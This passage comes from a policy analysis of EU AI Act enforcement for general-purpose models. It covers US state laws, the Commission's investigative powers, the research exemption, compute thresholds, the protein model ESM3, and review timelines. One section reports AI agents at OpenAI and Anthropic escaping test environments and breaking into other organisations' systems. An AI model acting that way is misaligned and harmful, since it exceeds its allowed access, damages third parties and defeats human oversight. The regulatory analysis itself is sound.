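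Illinois legislators built on both laws, hoping to create a national standard through state laws. They estimated that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the states have created "essentially a national framework", while Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) supports the first view, finding the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits.

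American states are copying AI laws from one another. Governor Newsom intended other states to copy California's SB 53 and called it a blueprint for them in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The EU may still have influenced New York's RAISE Act and the report by California's experts. American legislators could have read Article 55, which had been public since 2024, and drafts of the Code of Practice, which had been public since November of that year. The final Code cannot have shaped either the Act or the report, because it appeared in July 2025, after New York's legislature had passed the Act and California's experts had reported. Legislators could equally have worked from the safety frameworks that developers had already published, in which case the European and American rules would be similar without either having copied the other.

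The compute thresholds point to a separate American origin. SB 1047 drew heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and New York's original law used the same figure. A legislature copying the AI Act would more likely have chosen the Act's threshold of 10^25.

New York's experience also does not fit Bradford's account of how EU rules enter foreign law, in which companies that already follow the rules press for them at home. In New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsors presented the law as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying by large technology companies. Andrews attributes the weaker final text partly to industry pressure.

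The EU's duties and the state laws could still support each other indirectly. A developer that has to assess severe risks for the AI Office has less to gain from defeating a similar rule in California or New York, so repealing the EU's duties would give developers more reason to fight the state laws. But this effect is marginal, and both states passed theirs after the EU's duties had become law.

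### Foreign law in the EU's own explanations

The Commission's explanatory memorandum does not cite any foreign law as a reason for keeping the duties for general-purpose models. Neither do two more detailed Commission papers or the EU's final recitals.

The AI chapter of the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out the evidence behind the proposal. Commission staff surveyed companies that were voluntarily following parts of the Act early, and received 44 replies about costs and difficulties. They used these replies to estimate what the changes would save, but did not consider whether the companies faced similar duties elsewhere.

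The other, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), is a set of slides from a question-and-answer session with national officials on 1 December 2025. It covers 14 groups of changes to the AI Act. Only one concerns the chapter on general-purpose models, and it removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity. The Commission justified this change by its experience with the Code, not by events abroad.

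In the working document, the Commission's staff recorded one argument for restraint. They wrote that stakeholders "across all groups" wanted targeted changes and "no significant overhaul" of the Act, which they considered crucial for legal certainty. Meta had asked in the same consultation for a whole chapter to be deleted, so this description cannot cover every respondent. Still, the reported preference gave the Commission a reason unrelated to California to leave the model duties alone.

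National governments' reasons are harder to establish, because none of the general comments they sent the Council in February 2026 concerned the model duties. A minister or a member of Parliament could have cited the American laws in the trilogues, which were held in private, but the recitals do not contain that argument.

### The federal campaign against state laws

While the EU negotiated, the US government was trying to remove the state laws that might have reassured the EU. Trump's order of December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to make some funding depend on states' compliance. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In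 March, the White House sent Congress recommendations for national legislation.

The order did not stop states from regulating AI. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, writing that "the federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). But on 14 May 2026, a week after the EU's deal, Colorado replaced its law on high-risk AI with a narrower one that mainly requires companies to tell people when they use AI in important decisions.

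European lawmakers therefore could not be sure that California's law would last. This weakens the foreign-law explanation, since a developer that expected the state law not to survive would again have gained more from repeal in Europe. Meta's argument that Europe was isolating itself was also somewhat persuasive while Washington opposed regulation.

Yet the same uncertainty may have given some Europeans a reason to keep the duties. Repealing Article 55 would have looked riskier if nobody else could be relied on to supervise the most capable models. In that case, the EU would have kept its rules out of concern about AI, because other countries might not have any rules, which is nearly the opposite of lock-in.

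The federal government moved closer to the European position only in June 2026, with its voluntary reviews, and in September, with the accord. Someone looking back from the end of 2026 can easily overestimate how far other governments shared the EU's position when it made its decisions.

Foreign laws may matter more the next time the EU reconsiders the Act. The Commission is already reviewing the EU's digital laws as a whole, and its staff expect a formal evaluation of the AI Act in 2029. By then, if the state laws remain in force, developers will have followed California's for three years and had their first audits under Illinois's.

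## Enforcement since August 2026 and ways to weaken the duties without amending them

On 2 August 2026, six days after the AI Omnibus entered into force, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. But a duty can become much less effective without being amended if the regulator interprets it narrowly or lacks the staff to check compliance.

### What the Commission can now do

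*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three Commission powers of increasing severity. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to meet its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

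An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also trigger these powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, which can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk.

Christoph puts the maximum fine, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 101 sets the same limit for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1 per cent for those offences. A developer therefore cannot lower the maximum fine it faces by refusing to answer. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, stresses that blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own".

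The AI Office can get information from sources other than the developers themselves. It has opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with developers and a separate channel for companies that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the American developer withheld information that the Lyon firm needed for its recruitment tool, the firm could complain through that channel.

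### The procedural rules

The Commission needed detailed rules before it could use these powers smoothly. Lexis+ reports that it put these rules at the top of its AI Act priorities for 2026, while listing some other measures as "de-prioritised". It published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April, and adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date the rules entered into force, which was eight days after the powers did.

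The Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its parameters and the computers that host it. It can ask for everything the developer's employees can access, and can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Outside experts must be independent of AI companies, and the Commission checks their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

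AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the draft because employee-level access would mean something different at each company. According to PPC Land (2026), the association wanted access limited to what was "necessary and proportionate" and a way to contest the terms before complying. The final text keeps employee-level access but requires that it be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Developers can object to the choice of expert, but they have no special procedure for contesting the terms of access and would have to go to court.

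The Commission can investigate before it formally opens a case. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days, up from 14 in the draft, for a written answer of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the end of the offence to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

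In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a case if, at first sight, the developer appears to have broken the Act and serious damage is likely. This is its fastest way to act, but it may be vulnerable to a court challenge. Article 93 covers restrictions on a model but does not mention emergency orders, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power through a procedural measure.

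Civil society groups also wanted changes. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) says the Future of Life Institute supported the draft but made seven recommendations. The Commission made a small concession to developers by allowing an extra week for replies, but it kept the access it had proposed. At this stage, it was not using procedure to weaken the duties.

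### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, two days before it gained the power to demand answers from them, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

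Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. According to the European Commission, the panel was holding a special meeting that day on incidents involving loss of control.

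On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open them in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

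The Commission sent these requests within about ten weeks of gaining its powers, which is evidence that the duties have practical force. Signing the Code of Practice evidently did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from such requests after a serious incident. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Meta, which has not signed, also received one.

The Commission may find it difficult to fine the companies for the incidents themselves, because both companies disclosed them before 2 August 2026, when Article 101 began to apply. It would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment, or if a company gave misleading answers to the October requests.

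### Whether the Act covers tests inside a company

The companies may also argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats the Act's reach as an open question.

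Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support because its duty to assess risks extends to the development of a model. The word "development" would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt.

A company could answer that Article 55 applies only to developers that have placed a model on the market. On that reading, a developer must consider how it built a model once it releases it, but has no duties under the article for a model it never releases.

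Whether the exemption applies therefore depends largely on which models the agents were using. If European customers could already buy access to a model, tests on it came after its release, and the exemption would not apply. The companies have a better argument for an unreleased model, but the Commission might still claim that poor containment during the tests revealed weaknesses in how a company manages the risks of models it already sells.

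The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of an AI system outside a laboratory, carried out to gather data. The agents did reach real organisations, but an accidental escape does not fit this definition well.

The victims' location may also matter. According to Stanciuc, the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, so a breach with no victims in the EU would make a weaker case.

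If the Court of Justice accepted a broad research exemption, the systemic-risk duties would apply much less before release, when developers are testing abilities that nobody fully understands yet. This would cut the duties more than anything Parliament or the Council seriously considered in the omnibus, without requiring an amendment.

### Changing the threshold, the guidelines or the Code

The Commission can raise the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by delegated act, as Google and CCIA Europe wanted. Under Article 97, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, including absent ones, or a qualified majority in the Council. A delegated act therefore needs less support than raising the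 threshold in the omnibus, which would have required both institutions to approve the change.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would mainly help smaller developers and those with older models, because the newest models from the largest developers would probably stay above it. The Commission can also weaken the rules by leaving the threshold unchanged while more efficient training brings capable models below it.

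Guidelines are even easier to change, because neither Parliament nor the Council can veto them. They are not binding, but they determine how the AI Office applies the Act. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for its main training run and 2 × 10^24 to generate non-public synthetic data, which the guidelines count. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the Act's threshold. If the Commission stopped counting synthetic data, the model would fall below the threshold, even though the threshold itself had not changed.

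Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, and only when a case reaches it. A developer that benefits from narrow guidelines has no reason to sue, and outsiders often lack standing.

Revising the Code of Practice could also weaken the duties. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage revisions of the Code, particularly as technical standards emerge. Since July 2026, the Commission alone has decided whether a code is adequate. A new version could give developers longer to report incidents or allow more exceptions to outside evaluation. Signatories could then do less and still rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55. The Commission could instead use a revision to make the Code stricter, for instance by adding clearer rules on containing agents during tests.

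### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

The guidelines already exclude some models that might pose serious risks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to develop medicines, but it might also help someone develop a biological weapon.

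The paper divides such an attack into seven steps and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. It acknowledges that these judgements are subjective and rest on the model's documentation, and it cites researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. The paper therefore does not establish that ESM3 is dangerous, but it does show how a dangerous model could fall outside the systemic-risk duties.

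A model must count as general-purpose before it can count as posing systemic risk. The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but does not specify whether many tasks within biology are enough. The recitals could support either answer. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained in a certain way on a large amount of data, should count as general, and the smallest version of the biology model ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But the examples in Recital 99 are models that handle text, audio, images or video.

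The Commission's guidelines support the narrower reading. Their rule of thumb requires a minimum of 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasons that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. ESM3 does not use human language, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" among those outside the rules.

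Yet Annex XIII's criteria for designating systemic-risk models mention biological sequences as a possible kind of input or output, so lawmakers had apparently thought about such models. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act's vague definition and the Commission's narrow guidelines together create the gap.

The gap may be wider than they suggest. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations as the training compute of the smallest version, which anyone can download. But with the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual formula gives

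6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

or about one-fifteenth of the guidelines' minimum for a general-purpose model. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If the Commission dropped its language requirement, the largest version would then meet the rule of thumb, but the downloadable version still would not. The largest version is available only through an online service with safety filters, so the change would miss the version that worries the paper most.

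Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 individually, or it could revise its guidelines. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to pose systemic risk. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls. They prefer individual designation combined with new guidelines, which would need no legislation.

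The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, before it proposed the omnibus, so the ESM3 gap is not a result of the simplification campaign. But the gap does show how much power the Commission has to decide whom the duties cover. A broader reading could bring in European universities and drug companies and so create more political opposition to the duties within Europe.

### Staffing and negotiated enforcement

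Even if the duties stay unchanged, the AI Office needs enough staff to enforce them. Christoph describes the unit that supervises systemic-risk models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus added to the office's workload by making it responsible for more AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July 2026 the EU was adding a new enforcement team to the office.

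With too few staff, the AI Office could still read reports and respond to incidents that companies disclose, but running its own tests to discover what they had not disclosed would be harder. Most developers would then deal with the regulator mainly through paperwork, and the duties would be closer to the light burden that might explain why few companies fought them.

Enforcement can also be slow. In December 2023, the Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The case was against the social network X, which the Commission fined €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened this winter would end around the start of 2029.

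Many cases may end in a settlement. Under Article 93, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law and thinks it could produce real changes if the commitments are specific. A promise to have outsiders test containment before every major trial, for example, would be much easier to check than a promise to "strengthen safeguards".

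The Commission's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model shows why legal powers matter even when both sides prefer to negotiate. The Next Web reports that the Commission sought access to the model for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. Before then, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would "ensure" access if needed once its powers began in August, according to the IAPP. The Commission can now set a deadline and fine a developer that misses it.

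American pressure could discourage it from doing so. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion under another digital law in July 2026. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade negotiations. The Commission's leaders can therefore delay or soften a case for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

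Weak enforcement can even help the duties survive, because it lowers what developers would gain from repeal. Strict enforcement has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, a developer that would do €8 million of the €10 million of work anyway had no reason to lobby. Suppose it now also faces a 1 per cent chance of a €4 billion fine, which adds €40 million to the expected cost of the duties. Its gain from seeking repeal becomes

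0.2 × (50 − 8) − 1 = 7.4

or €7.4 million, instead of a loss of €600,000. The first large fine could therefore turn companies that have accepted the rules into opponents of them.

### When the duties could be reopened

The AI Act has its own review clause, Article 112, which the omnibus left unchanged. The table shows its timetable alongside those for the Digital Fitness Check (the wider review of EU digital law) and the renewal of the Commission's power over the threshold.

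| Date | Step | Relevance to the model duties |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2027 | Expected report of the Digital Fitness Check | Could recommend changes to overlapping rules |
| By 2 August 2028 | Review of the AI Office's powers and resources | Could lead to stronger enforcement |
| August 2029 | Renewal of the power to change the threshold | Automatic unless Parliament or the Council objects |
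| By 2 August 2029 | Review of the whole Act | Could come with a proposal to amend any part |
| By 2 August 2031 | Assessment of enforcement | Could lead to a separate EU agency |

The annual reviews under Article 112 cover only the list of high-risk uses and the banned practices. According to the text published in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first scheduled review broad enough to include the content of the duties for general-purpose models is due in 2029. But Article 112 also requires the Commission to propose amendments whenever necessary, and the Commission proposed the omnibus without waiting for any of the major reviews.

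The Fitness Check is the earliest scheduled opportunity. According to the IAPP (2026), its consultation opened on the day the Commission proposed the omnibus and closed on 11 March 2026 with slightly fewer than 200 submissions. The IAPP also found its scope unclear. In its response, CCIA Europe (2026) asked for compulsory impact assessments of late changes to draft laws. The model chapter never had such an assessment. Agence Europe's Isalia Stieffatre reports that the Fitness Check is due in the first quarter of 2027.

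The consultation asked particularly about conflicts between rules on data, online services and cybersecurity. If the Commission keeps that focus, the model duties most at risk would be those that overlap with other laws, such as incident reporting and cybersecurity. The duty to evaluate a model for dangerous abilities has no close equivalent elsewhere in EU law, so the Commission would have little reason to remove it as a duplicate.

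The Commission has not signalled a new attempt to cut the model duties. Commissioner Michael McGrath said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). However, simplification remains a high priority in the Commission's 2027 work programme, according to *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, an article by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

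The 2029 review falls shortly after that year's European elections. The outgoing Commission will probably write the report, and its successor will have to decide whether to act on it.
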